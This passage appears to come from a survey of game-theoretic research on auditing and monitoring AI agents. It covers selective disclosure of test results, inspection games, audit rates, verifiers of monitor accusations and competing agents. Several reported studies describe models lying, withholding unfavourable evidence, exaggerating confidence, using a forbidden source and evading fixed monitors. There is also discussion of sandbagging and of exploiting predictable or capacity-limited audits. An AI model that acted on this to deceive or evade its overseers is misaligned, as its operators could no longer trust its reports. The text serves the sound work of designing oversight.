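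*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a more general test for problems in which the agent has finitely many strategies. Commitment doesn't help the judge if the judge's best payoff changes continuously when it makes small changes to its optimal rule. If a tiny change could make the agent suddenly behave much worse, the judge may need to commit to the exact rule. In Hancart's example, one type of agent has extra evidence against itself and cares little whether it gets the middle decision or the top one. The judge can promise that type the middle decision for revealing the evidence, and give everyone else a gamble between the top and bottom decisions. After seeing the evidence, the judge would rather choose the bottom decision, so the agent can believe the promise only if the judge is committed to it.

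Hart and colleagues apply their results to the right to remain silent, and conclude that courts should be free to treat a defendant's silence as evidence against them. Similarly, if the conditions above hold, an operator has no reason to tell a monitor to ignore missing test results for the sake of fairness.

People do not behave quite as the theory predicts. In an experiment by Osun and Ozbay, in a paper also called *Evidence Games*, commitment made evaluations more accurate and also raised the rewards of the people being evaluated. They suggest that some people dislike lying enough to reveal unfavorable evidence even when this lowers their reward, and that a judge who commits to a rule in advance can take this into account when designing it. If training gives an AI agent a similar tendency, publishing a rule could also help when judging that agent.

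### When the monitor only approves or blocks

Unravelling requires the agent to gain from every small improvement in the monitor's opinion. But an agent that wants approval has no reason to show more evidence once it has shown enough to get it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies what happens when the judge has only a few possible decisions.

In the example with ten tests, suppose the monitor knows that ten tests ran but the agent chooses which passes to show. A change that passes exactly eight tests is 65% likely to be sound, and one that passes seven is only 17% likely. A sceptical monitor would count every missing result as a failure and require at least eight passes. It would then make 941 correct decisions, as many as with the full log.

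But in another equilibrium, the agent shows exactly six passes for every change that has at least six. Some of these changes passed all ten tests, so a change with six visible passes is 53% likely to be sound, and the monitor approves it. The agent gets 563 approvals and the monitor makes only 736 correct decisions. Neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

With commitment, the agent could get about 599 approvals from the same ten tests by also including some of the changes with five passes. Titova and Zhang prove that, when the judge has two possible decisions and some mild conditions hold, the agent's best equilibrium without commitment falls short of the commitment result by at most the frequency of one borderline category. Here that category is the 173 changes with exactly five passes, and the shortfall is 36. If the evidence is more finely graded, each category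 is smaller and the agent can get closer to what it would get with commitment.

Coarse evidence can restrict the agent more. If the agent could only make true statements about whether a change was sound, it would have to treat all unsound changes alike and would again get only the 300 sound ones approved. Titova and Zhang show, however, that irrelevant labels are enough to remove this restriction. Suppose each change has a serial number, and the agent states that a change "is on this list of 600", where the list contains all 300 sound changes and 300 unsound ones. The monitor can check that each statement is true, but the agent still gets its full 600 approvals.

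Publishing a rule is useful here, even though Glazer and Rubinstein's result implies that it cannot improve on the monitor's best equilibrium. If the operator announces that missing results count as failures, or that a list is not evidence of soundness, the agent can no longer rely on the equilibrium it prefers.

Scepticism about missing evidence is not always reasonable. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) describes a centrist politician who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for the country. A voter who learned the answer would elect that challenger, but a voter who is unsure prefers to keep the politician, so the politician wants to stay silent in either case. In one equilibrium, the voter treats silence as strong evidence for, say, the left-wing challenger, so silence no longer helps the politician. But nothing justifies this reading,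 because the politician gains equally from silence whichever challenger is better.

Gieczewski and Titova reject an equilibrium if a group of sender types could announce that they will all send a certain message, and all would gain if the judge interpreted the announcement correctly. This criterion rules out the voter's arbitrary suspicion but allows the judge's best outcome in Hart and colleagues' evidence games. Suspicion of missing test results is reasonable because agents whose changes failed tests gain the most from withholding results. In the coding example, the criterion allows both the equilibrium where the judge demands six passes and the one where it demands eight, because agents whose changes win approval have nothing more to gain and the others could not win approval as a group.

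### Judges that pay to check claims

Checking often takes time or money, so a judge must choose which claims to check. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested language models on this problem with a game called MixTalk. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and writes a description that may omit or misstate them. It wants the judge to overestimate some of the facts, and each claim it makes slightly lowers its score. For half of the facts, the judge can check the sender's claims, but each check lowers the judge's score and the number of checks is limited. The judge then estimates all the facts. If a check exposes a lie, the sender is penalized.

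Five models played both sender and judge, with 90 games for each pairing at each size. The judges were about equally accurate (0.83 to 0.86 in the smaller game) but differed much more in how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1 mini was as accurate as GPT-5 mini, but it spent 1.03 on checks and had an average payoff of −0.20, while GPT-5 mini spent 0.28 and had an average payoff of 0.56. Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that good senders tend to be poor judges and vice versa, but five models are weak evidence for this, and GPT-4.1 mini was poor in both roles.

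The judges were not very sceptical when senders left facts out. In the smaller game, they marked missing facts down by only 0.03 to 0.10 in total, compared with what they would have expected before reading the message. In the larger game, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini did not mark them down at all, although senders left out half or more of what mattered to them. Senders have no reason to reveal bad news if a judge draws no conclusion from missing facts. Still, it would have been a mistake to assume the worst about every missing fact, because claims cost money and a sender might omit a fact just to save it.

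Mahmud and colleagues then varied how much the judge could check, using Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the judge. When claims carried no penalty and the judge could check nothing, the sender lied and exaggerated much more. When the judge automatically learned the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying but left out unfavourable facts instead, contrary to the full disclosure that unravelling predicts. The judge was still most accurate in this version, and it was least accurate when it could check nothing.

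A simple change to the prompt made checking more efficient. The researchers looked at which claims the most successful judge in each game had checked and how much it had spent. They then gave Grok 4.1 Fast a summary of this information and a spending limit 25% above the average. In the larger game, Grok's spending on checks fell by 18.7% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy. In the smaller game, its payoff rose by only 0.8%.

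This test reused the senders' earlier messages, so the senders had no chance to adapt. A sender that knew which claims the judge usually left unchecked could lie in those claims, unless the judge chose some of its checks at random.

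## Deciding how often to audit and what to penalise

Random audits deter an agent from lying only if they are frequent enough and the agent is penalised for failing one. If the auditor responds to incentives too, heavier penalties may only lead it to check less, without making the agent more honest.

### The inspection game

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI system that does a task, called the solver, and another that decides whether to check the result, called the auditor. On each task the solver can behave or misbehave, for example by submitting plausible code that it knows is probably wrong. Misbehaving gains it 1. If an audit finds misbehaviour, the solver's reward is 5 lower than it would otherwise be, a difference called the penalty gap here. The solver therefore gains from misbehaving when

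1 > 5 × (probability of an audit),

that is, when the auditor checks less than 20% of tasks.

The auditor earns 3 for catching misbehaviour. Each audit costs it 1, and it loses another 1 for a false alarm if the work turns out to be good. If the solver behaves with probability b, the auditor's average gain from an audit is

3(1 − b) − b − 1 = 2 − 4b,

which is positive only if the solver behaves less than half the time.

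If the auditor always checked, the solver would always behave, and the auditor would then do better by not checking. But if it never checked, the solver would always misbehave, and the auditor would do better by checking. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The auditor checks 20% of tasks, which makes the solver indifferent, and the solver behaves half the time, which makes the auditor indifferent.

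If the operator doubles the penalty gap to 10, auditing 10% of tasks is enough to make the solver indifferent, so the number of audits halves. The solver still misbehaves half the time, because its behaviour in equilibrium depends only on the auditor's payoffs, which have not changed. Agarwal and colleagues credit this result, the "paradox of penalties", to papers George Tsebelis published in 1989 and 1990. To improve the solver's behaviour, the operator would have to change the auditor's payoffs. Raising the reward for a catch from 3 to 7 would make the solver behave 75% of the time, and halving the cost of an audit would make it behave 62.5% of the time.

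People only partly fit this prediction. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, heavier penalties reduced inspection, but also improved behaviour more than the equilibrium predicts.

### Committing to an audit rate

An auditor that commits to checking just over 20% of tasks avoids the problem. The solver then always does better by behaving, and the auditor checks only slightly more often than before. But because this auditor never catches anything, it loses 2 on every audit, or about 0.4 per task, whereas in the equilibrium it breaks even. An auditor trained on these rewards would learn to stop checking, so the commitment has to come from the operator, for instance through software that makes the auditor check randomly chosen tasks.

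The coding example shows how much this is worth. Suppose the agent can label any change "sound", and the monitor blocks every change without the label. The agent gains 1 if the monitor approves a faulty change and loses 4 if an audit exposes it, so the gap is again 5. An audit reveals the truth but reduces the monitor's payoff by a tenth of the value of a correct decision. A monitor that decides case by case will audit only if at least 10% of the labelled changes are faulty. In equilibrium, the agent labels all 300 sound changes and about 33 faulty ones, and the monitor audits a fifth of the labelled changes.

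| How the monitor audits | Agent's loss if exposed | False labels | Audits | Faulty changes approved | Correct decisions, less audit costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | 4 | 33 | 67 | 27 | 967 |
| Case by case | 9 | 33 | 33 | 30 | 967 |
| Committed to just over 20% | 4 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 994 |
| Committed to just over 10% | 9 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 997 |

The heavier penalty saves 30 audits if the judge commits to its audit rates, but lets slightly more faulty changes through if the judge doesn't. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves that a judge that commits is never worse off when penalties are heavier or audits take fewer resources. If the penalty doubles, the judge can halve its audit rate and agents still face the same expected penalty.

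### Planning for the worst equilibrium

At an audit rate of exactly 20%, the coding agent would be indifferent between honesty and labelling all 700 faulty changes as sound. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the judge. In their example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs the judge 1, and an applicant who falsely claims the higher payment loses 4 if the judge audits the claim. If the judge audits a higher claim with probability p, applicants gain by lying when 2 − 4p > 1 and are indifferent when p is exactly a quarter, so the judge has to audit more than a quarter of the higher claims.

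If it audits 24% of them, everyone claims the higher payment and the judge's average payoff is 0.24. If it audits 26%, everyone is honest and its payoff is 1.87. There is no best rate, because the judge can always do slightly better by moving closer to 25% from above, but this hardly matters in practice. Auditing 30% still gives a payoff of 1.85. An operator who is unsure of the agent's incentives should therefore audit a little more than seems necessary. (With approval thresholds, it was safer to demand slightly too little.)

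When there are several levels of claim, the judge must audit a larger share of the higher ones. Suppose three levels are worth 1, 2 and 3 to an agent, and the penalties for falsely claiming the upper two are 4 and 5. To keep an agent at the lowest level honest, the judge must audit just over (2 − 1)/4 = 25% of claims to the middle level and just over (3 − 1)/5 = 40% of claims to the top one. It need not audit claims to the lowest level, since nobody gains by making them falsely. Similarly, a label that allows code straight into production needs to be audited more often than one that only allows it into a test environment.

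These rates depend on what agents stand to gain and lose, not on how many changes are faulty, so an operator can deter lying without knowing the prior. The operator needs the prior only to decide whether full deterrence is worthwhile, since Das and colleagues find that tolerating some false claims is sometimes better. They also give an algorithm that learns which audit rates to use when the prior is unknown and keeps changing. The average amount per round by which it does worse than the best fixed rates in hindsight shrinks towards zero.

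A fixed number of audits is riskier than a fixed rate. Suppose the operator of the coding monitor can do only 61 audits and has promised to approve every labelled change that it does not audit. If the agent labels only the 300 sound changes, the monitor audits just over 20% of them, which is enough to deter lying. But each false label lowers the chance that any other is audited, and if the agent labels all 1,000 changes, the rate falls to about 6% and the agent does better by lying. By Das and colleagues' formula, the operator needs capacity for more than 200 audits to rule this out, although it would use only about 60 of them if the agent were honest. Their model has many separate agents, who would have to coordinate to make such a switch, but a single agent can make it alone, and many copies of one model might well make it together.

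### Audits that make mistakes

So far, audits have always revealed the truth. Suppose instead that an audit condemns 80% of bad work and 10% of good work. Misbehaving now raises the chance of a bad verdict by only 70 percentage points, so the required audit rate rises from 20% to

1 / (0.7 × 5) ≈ 29%.

If the solver also does the opposite of what it intends 5% of the time, the rate rises to about 32%.

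Mistakes also affect the auditor's incentives. In Agarwal and colleagues' version of the game with errors, the auditor earns its reward whenever it returns a verdict of "bad", even if that verdict is wrong. With 10% false alarms and costs of 1 as before, a reward above 19 makes it profitable to audit a solver that always behaves. The paradox disappears because the auditor no longer has a reason to stop auditing, but the operator now rewards it for false accusations.

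Agarwal and colleagues propose a safer design in which an auditor screens the solver's answers and a more reliable but more expensive judge, such as a human or a debate, reviews only some of them. The judge reviews every answer the auditor flags as wrong and a random share of the rest. Software draws the random sample after the answers and flags are final, and neither the solver nor the auditor sees which answers it picked. If the review finds an error that the auditor missed, both models lose points, so the auditor can't earn an easy reward by staying silent.

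Random review alone may not deter the solver. If the auditor flags nothing and the judge reviews 5% of answers with the error rates above, the expected penalty for misbehaving is 0.05 × 0.7 × 5 = 0.175, well below the gain of 1. If the auditor flags 60% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, the expected penalty is about 2.4, which is enough. The random sample is mainly useful for checking the auditor's work. To estimate the overall error rate, the operator has to count each unflagged answer in a 5% sample 20 times. If the judge finds three errors among these sampled answers, about 60 unflagged answers are probably wrong.

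### Training the solver and the auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues warn that models in training may never settle into the equilibrium, because their behaviour changes gradually. When audits are frequent, the solver learns to behave. The auditor then learns to stop checking, and the solver starts to misbehave again. An operator would most like good behaviour with few audits, but that is not an equilibrium as long as the solver gains anything by misbehaving. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. A controller chooses one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models on it for a while, measures the result, and increasingly favours the sets that have recently worked best.

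They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test intended to expose a bug or declined. On the controller's own scale, a correct program that the auditor left alone scored 1, a caught error 0.5, a task the solver declined 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1.

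Agarwal and colleagues call an incorrect program a hallucination and report hallucinations as a share of all attempts and refusals. On held-out tasks, the rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with changing rewards. It was 59.8% and 60.8% with two fixed sets of rewards, and 62.2% when they trained only the solver. The rate with changing rewards was therefore 52% lower than the best of these baselines. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, it was 56.8%, which is 32% lower than the 84.0% with one of the fixed sets.

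Much of the improvement came from declining more tasks. On LiveCodeBench, the solver solved fewer problems than with those fixed rewards, and it scored lower on the controller's scale than the original model. But it was good at choosing which tasks to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer the tasks it had declined, it was wrong 99% of the time, compared with 85% across all tasks. Simply rewarding refusals did not produce this selectivity, as a solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining learned to decline 97.5% of tasks.

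With one of the fixed sets of rewards, the auditor was declining to write a test 99.7% of the time by the 46th of 80 rounds. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as the collapse that the inspection game predicts. However, about 60% of the solver's answers to held-out tasks were still wrong at the end, so there were many errors left to catch. The auditor may have stopped partly because it wrote poor tests, since the penalty for an invalid test was twice the reward for a catch. The study also had only one training run per method, and none of the baselines switched rewards at random. It is therefore unclear how much the controller's choices mattered, especially as its final estimates for the eight sets of rewards were nearly equal.

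### Checking one claim instead of all of them

An audit can be cheaper if it checks only part of what an agent says. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, study agents that attach structured claims to a proposal, such as "risk is within the limit", which software can compare with the facts. If a successful lie gains the agent V and a detected one costs it L, then, leaving aside the cost of writing the claims, lying does not pay if the probability of detection is at least

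V / (V + L).

With V = 1 and L = 4 this is 20%, as before.

Suppose a submission contains four claims, one of them false, and each audit checks one claim at random. An audit then finds the lie only a quarter of the time, so the operator has to audit 80% of submissions, instead of the 20% that would be enough with full audits. Both approaches take the same number of checks. Spot checks save effort only if the agent has to lie in several claims at once. If two of the four claims are false, spot-checking 40% of submissions is enough, which halves the number of checks.

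In Bańka and Chudziak's experiment, one copy of GPT-4.1 played a trader proposing deals and another played a risk manager who audited 30% of them. Bad deals made up 0.6% of approvals when each audit checked one claim and 1.0% when it checked all four. GPT-4.1 probably just had little tendency to lie in this game. Bańka and Chudziak attribute the low rate with single checks to deterrence, but by their own condition, deterrence requires a 33% chance of detection with the standard payoffs (V = 1, L = 2), and auditing 30% of deals cannot provide that. The single-claim audits never found a false claim, and bad deals were also below 1% of approvals when there were no audits.

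The structured claims had a larger effect on good deals. The risk manager approved over 96% of acceptable deals near the risk limit when the trader made such claims, and at most about 9% when it made none. This difference is partly due to the design, since the risk manager was instructed to reject most borderline deals without claims. The experiment also did not test a trader that explained itself in ordinary prose, so it cannot show how much the structure itself helped.

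### Checking the monitor's accusations

A monitor that earns rewards for catching agents has an incentive to invent offences. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a fixed verifier that checks the monitor's reports. The monitor reads the full record of the agent's work and either describes a deception or reports that it found none. It scores c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there is none, and −c for a false accusation or a missed deception. When the verifier confirms a deception, the agent loses points in proportion to the monitor's score.

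With a perfect verifier, the monitor always does best by reporting correctly. The agent then does best by being honest, as long as the penalty exceeds what it could gain by deceiving. The monitor has no reason to stop reading the record once the agent is honest, because reading takes no effort. If reading did take effort, this would be an inspection game again, since a monitor that expected an honest agent could save effort by reporting "no deception" without reading the record.

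This result holds even if the verifier makes some mistakes. Without mistakes, the monitor's correct report scores at least c more than any incorrect one. If the verifier's average score for any report is off by at most ε, this gap shrinks by at most 2ε, so the correct report still scores higher as long as ε < c/2. The penalty must also be large enough to deter the agent despite these errors.

To make the verifier's job easier, Li and colleagues require the monitor to quote both the suspicious behaviour and the evidence for it. Software confirms that the quotations appear in the record, and a language model then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. In one test, agents answered questions by searching for information but also had access to a forbidden source containing the correct answers. These are the results for agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small language model:

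| How the agent was trained | Used the forbidden source | Answered correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 37.0% | 35.1% |
| Fixed monitor whose critiques a verifier checks | 24.8% | 37.6% |
| The same, but training the monitor too | 0.0% | 47.4% |

Agents facing a fixed monitor sometimes stopped cheating at first and then found ways around it. Training the monitor prevented this, even when it had only 3 billion parameters. Without the software check on quotations, the verifier accepted about half of the monitor's false accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source almost every time.

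Li and colleagues report that their verifier's error is within the limit of c/2. However, they calculate it from average error rates, and the theorem concerns the worst error on any single report. Because the verifier never changes, longer training might also teach the other models to exploit its weaknesses. Use of a forbidden tool is easy to prove from a log, but in a role-playing test where deception was a matter of wording, GPT-5.6 Sol still judged 7.2% of the trained agent's answers deceptive, compared with 18.1% for the best baseline.

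### When refused work leaves no evidence

Sometimes an operator learns the truth only about work it accepts. A coding monitor is in this position if faults appear only when approved code is running. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do each task herself or pay an AI agent to do it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. It is paid even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she learns about it only from the tasks she delegates.

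Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium when there are two rounds. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. An agent would then exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't harm its reputation.

How much the agent exaggerates depends on how much it would lose from a failure. Suppose a hard task has a 20% chance of success, and the agent would lose the user's trust after one failure. If it claims high confidence, it gains this round's fee but has an 80% chance of losing the next one. It always exaggerates if it values the current fee at more than 80% of the next, and only some of the time if it is more patient than that.

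But among these patient agents, greater patience does not generally reduce exaggeration further. Instead, the user forgives failures more often, just as the auditor in the inspection game checks less when the penalty is heavier. Agents also exaggerate more when the user trusts them more, because she is then more willing to blame a failure on bad luck.

An agent can also hide its weaknesses by reporting low confidence, since a refused task can't fail. However, strategic agents that are likely to succeed report low confidence only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest. Otherwise, they gain more from reporting high confidence.

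In an experiment, Arghal and colleagues told a language model its true chance of success and asked it to maximise its fees. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, it was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked directly and by 19 points in the game. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the gap between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones fell from 0.285 to 0.139.

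Arghal and colleagues used the behaviour they measured in the first experiment to calculate that a user who believed the agent's reports would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated could recover only 29% of that loss. She could not recover the rest because the agent gave the same report for tasks it would probably complete and tasks it would probably fail.

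A coding operator could reduce the problem by testing a random sample of blocked changes, so that blocking a change no longer guarantees that its fault stays hidden. But the operator should be careful about penalising single failures. An honest agent that reports an 80% chance of success will fail one time in five, so the operator has to compare the agent's reports with its results over many changes.

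### How the use of results changes behaviour

An agent responds both to the chance of an audit and to what the operator will do with the result. Tian (2026) builds a general model of this problem in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*. In each period the agent makes a report, may learn something more, and then acts, possibly unobserved. The operator commits in advance to rules for how current reports and evidence determine future permissions and rewards. Tian distinguishes verification, which limits the claims an agent can make, from monitoring, which produces evidence about its abilities or actions. The model also separates how much evidence monitoring can produce from how the operator uses it.

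The operator can also penalise the coding agent by restricting its future permissions. If failing an audit also meant losing access worth five future approvals, the penalty gap would rise from 5 to 10, and the operator would need to audit only 10% of labelled changes. As with reputation, this works only if the agent's payoff includes later periods.

Rewarding a clean record with fewer audits can give the agent a reason to label falsely. Suppose the operator cuts the audit rate to 5% after a month without a failed audit, and the gap stays at 5. The agent then gains 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75 on average from each false label. The month's results are accurate, but they are little evidence of how the agent will behave after the cut.

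In Tian's model, better monitoring gives the operator more options, but disclosing everything it reveals isn't always best. An operator that announced which changes it would audit, for instance, would invite false labels on all the others.

An agent may also respond by hiding what it can do. Tian draws on work by Bergemann, Koh and Morris in which a capable agent can pass for a weaker one, but a weak agent cannot fake abilities it lacks. If a high score on an evaluation leads to tighter restrictions, a capable agent gains by doing badly on purpose. An operator that wants an accurate score has to make a high score worth at least as much to the agent as a low one.

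Tian's results give some support to granting an agent autonomy in stages. In a simple version of the model, the agent's private characteristics change gradually, and the relevance of what it knew about itself at the start falls by a constant factor each period. The restrictions the operator imposes because of that initial knowledge shrink at the same rate. But the restrictions that prevent hidden misbehaviour need not shrink, so an operator may have to keep auditing an agent long after learning how capable the agent is.

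## Drawing on several senders with different interests

Auditing an agent to find out what it has left out takes the operator's time and money. The operator can instead ask a second agent that gains from revealing what the first one left out.

### When a rival forces disclosure

Suppose a coding agent runs ten tests and shows the monitor only three that passed, and the monitor doesn't know how many were run. A rival agent that has the same ten results and gains whenever the monitor blocks a change will show the failures. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that even a judge that takes evidence at face value can reach the right decision if, whenever it is about to make a mistake, some sender prefers the correct decision and can prove its case.

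In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), several senders each choose which tests to run. The judge knows which tests they chose, and nobody can fake a result. A sender can add to the information the others provide but cannot remove any of it. An outcome is therefore an equilibrium only if no sender would gain by revealing more.

In the coding example, when the agent is the only sender, its best scheme wins 600 approvals, exactly half of them for sound changes. A rival that gains one point for each blocked change can get 599 of these blocked by proving that the other one is sound. The monitor approves the proven change, but the remaining 599 include 299 sound changes and 300 unsound ones, so it blocks them all.

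The coding agent would then reveal more to win some approvals back. Whenever the monitor is unsure about a group of changes, one of the two agents gains by splitting the group further: the coding agent if the posterior is below one half, and the rival if it is one half or higher. The only equilibrium is full disclosure, with 300 approvals and 1,000 correct decisions. (Gentzkow and Kamenica consider only equilibria in which senders do not choose their tests at random.)

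If the second agent also wanted approvals, the scheme with 600 approvals would remain an equilibrium, because neither agent would gain by adding information. Full disclosure would be an equilibrium too, since neither agent could undo it alone. The monitor could not predict which of the two it would get.

Gentzkow and Kamenica consider three ways to increase competition: stopping senders from colluding, adding more senders, and making their interests less alike. None of these makes the set of equilibrium outcomes strictly less informative. This result depends on each sender being able to add any information it likes to what the others reveal. Their *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) shows that when senders can't do this, competition can reduce what the judge learns. Suppose two agents that both want approvals each hold half of an encrypted test log, and neither half is readable alone. If they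 acted together, they would hand over the log, because the monitor would then approve the 300 sound changes. But if they act separately and one withholds its half, the other gains nothing by handing over its own. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to withhold their halves and for the monitor to block every change.

Competition can also help when each agent describes only its own work, as when several agents submit rival versions of a change and the judge picks one. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that each sender in such a contest reveals more as the number of senders grows, approaching full disclosure.

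The behavior of several senders is harder to predict than that of one. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies senders that choose their schemes simultaneously and draw their messages independently. Even with two senders, finding one sender's best reply to the other is NP-hard when there are many states and actions. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so no fast general method is known for that either. Full disclosure of the judge's best action is an equilibrium if the judge has a single best action in every state and the senders have enough messages, but there may be other equilibria. Hossain and colleagues also searched by computer for outcomes that no sender could improve on by a small change, and found some that suited the senders better than full disclosure. An assessor therefore cannot assume that rival senders will tell the judge everything.

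### Agents whose biases cancel out

The rival in the coding example wanted the exact opposite of what the coding agent wanted. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a condition that also covers agents whose interests partly overlap. Let u(a, y) be the judge's payoff from action a in state y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the payoffs of k agents. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

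|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In other words, some weighted average of the agents' payoffs must come within ε of the judge's own, apart from a constant. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull. No single agent has to be close to the judge.

Suppose two agents, A and B, both know which changes are sound. Each earns one point when the monitor makes a correct decision. A also earns two points for each approval, while B loses two.

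| Monitor's decision | Monitor | A | B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a sound change | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Approves an unsound change | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Blocks a sound change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks an unsound change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A does best if the monitor approves everything and B does best if it blocks everything, but the average of their payoffs equals the monitor's, so ε is 0. The biases can differ in size. If B lost four points for each approval, weights of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B would still cancel them out.

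Now suppose the monitor tries out both agents' reporting policies and then relies only on the one that serves it better. Let s be the number of correct decisions in equilibrium and q the number of approvals, so that A earns s + 2q and B earns s − 2q. If s were below 1,000, either agent could win the monitor over by switching to complete honesty, which would earn A 1,600 points and B 400. In equilibrium neither gains by switching, so

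s + 2q ≥ 1,600 and s − 2q ≥ 400.

Adding the two gives 2s ≥ 2,000, so the monitor must be right about all 1,000 changes. If A persuaded the monitor with its usual scheme of 600 approvals, B would earn −500 and do better by offering the truth.

The general proof adds up the same inequalities with the weights from the condition. The approximation can be off by ε on each side, so the judge loses at most 2ε compared with consulting a perfectly aligned agent. Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result, which assume different things about the judge:

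| How the judge uses the agents | What else must hold | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to all of them and responds optimally | A perfectly aligned agent could lead it to its best action | 2ε |
| Talks to all of them, reports its own estimates honestly and chooses with some randomness | The judge's and agents' information overlaps enough, and they talk for long enough | 2ε, plus estimation error, plus a loss from the randomness |
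| Tries all of them, then uses only the best | Nothing further | 2ε |

In the second version, the judge is more likely to choose actions it rates highly but does not always choose the best one. Its loss is at most log(number of actions)/λ, where λ measures how sharply it favours better actions. With two actions and λ = 10, that is about 0.07 per decision. Estimation error is a bigger problem, because the paper's formula requires about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee estimates within 0.1, with a 10% chance of failure. Real conversations may need far fewer, but the theorem does not show this.

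The third version is the most practical for an operator, who can test several review agents on the same changes and keep the best one. But the argument works only if the rejected agents still have a stake in the monitor's decisions. B offered the truth to prevent wrong approvals, and an agent rewarded only for the changes it reviews would not have that incentive. An operator who trains the agents could reward each one based on the monitor's final decisions, whether or not the monitor used its advice.

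All three versions also assume that the judge knows the agents' policies and updates correctly, that the agents can commit to those policies, and that they have reached an equilibrium. The equilibrium assumption matters even when the biases cancel exactly. Collina and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each act as if the other did not exist. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer makes half of the guilty look the same as the innocent. The judge combines what they reveal and is right two thirds of the time, no better than if she convicted everyone. Two agents trained separately against the same judge could produce a similar result.

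### When the agents share a bias

If B also earned two points for each approval, every weighted average of the two payoffs would favour approval just as strongly. Both agents could offer the scheme with 600 approvals, and neither would gain by offering a more honest one. The monitor would judge 700 changes correctly, as with one agent, and adding ten more agents with the same bias would not improve that.

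A doctor who consults medical AI models would face the same difficulty if they all favoured expensive drugs. In Collina and colleagues' example, each model favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. Those biases cancel out if every relevant company has a model on the market, but a shared preference for drugs over other treatments would remain.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent that cares only about approvals and a rival that cares only about blocks do not meet it, because their average payoff is the same whatever the monitor does. They still end up revealing everything, as in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model.

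The agents also need to know the same things. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), allows the agents to have different information, but its guarantee then covers only what every agent in the group that meets the condition could have told the judge. If A planted a backdoor that B cannot find, B cannot tell the judge about it, and competition does not force A to reveal it.

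The follow-up also considers agents that advise several users at once. If the agents can use a different policy for each user, every user still gets the guarantee. If they must use one policy for everyone, the users may all learn nothing. For example, suppose one agent earns one point if user 1 learns the truth and two if user 2 stays ignorant, and a second agent has the same preferences with the users swapped. Each agent earns one point if both users learn the truth and two if neither does, so both agents stay silent. An operator that relies on competition should therefore check whether the agents can tailor their reports to its own monitor.

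### How well the condition holds in data

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of language models match a person's preferences better than any one model does. They had GPT-4.1 mini play an ordinary person and rate 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, then rate them again under 100 reworded versions of its instructions. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, they compared the ratings given under 100 such versions with the average ratings of real viewers.

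The best weighted combination of all 100 versions had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version on ETHICS and 75% lower on MovieLens. (When the weights had to add up to 1, the figures were 52% and 71%.) It gave weight to about 18 of the versions on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single version. On OpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from real people and nine language models, the best combination came closer to individual respondents than any single model did.

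These tests measure average error, but the theorems require the error to be small for every action and state. A combination could match the judge's preferences on nearly all changes and still be far off on the few that matter most. The models also only gave ratings, so the tests don't measure how they would behave if they had something to gain.

A separate simulation calculated equilibria for up to six agents, using small tables of payoffs in place of language models. The judge always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and usually better. Adding a second agent helped considerably in most cases. In the follow-up, the condition also held fairly well on OpinionQA when the users were demographic groups, though some groups were harder to match than others.

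### An expert and a quack

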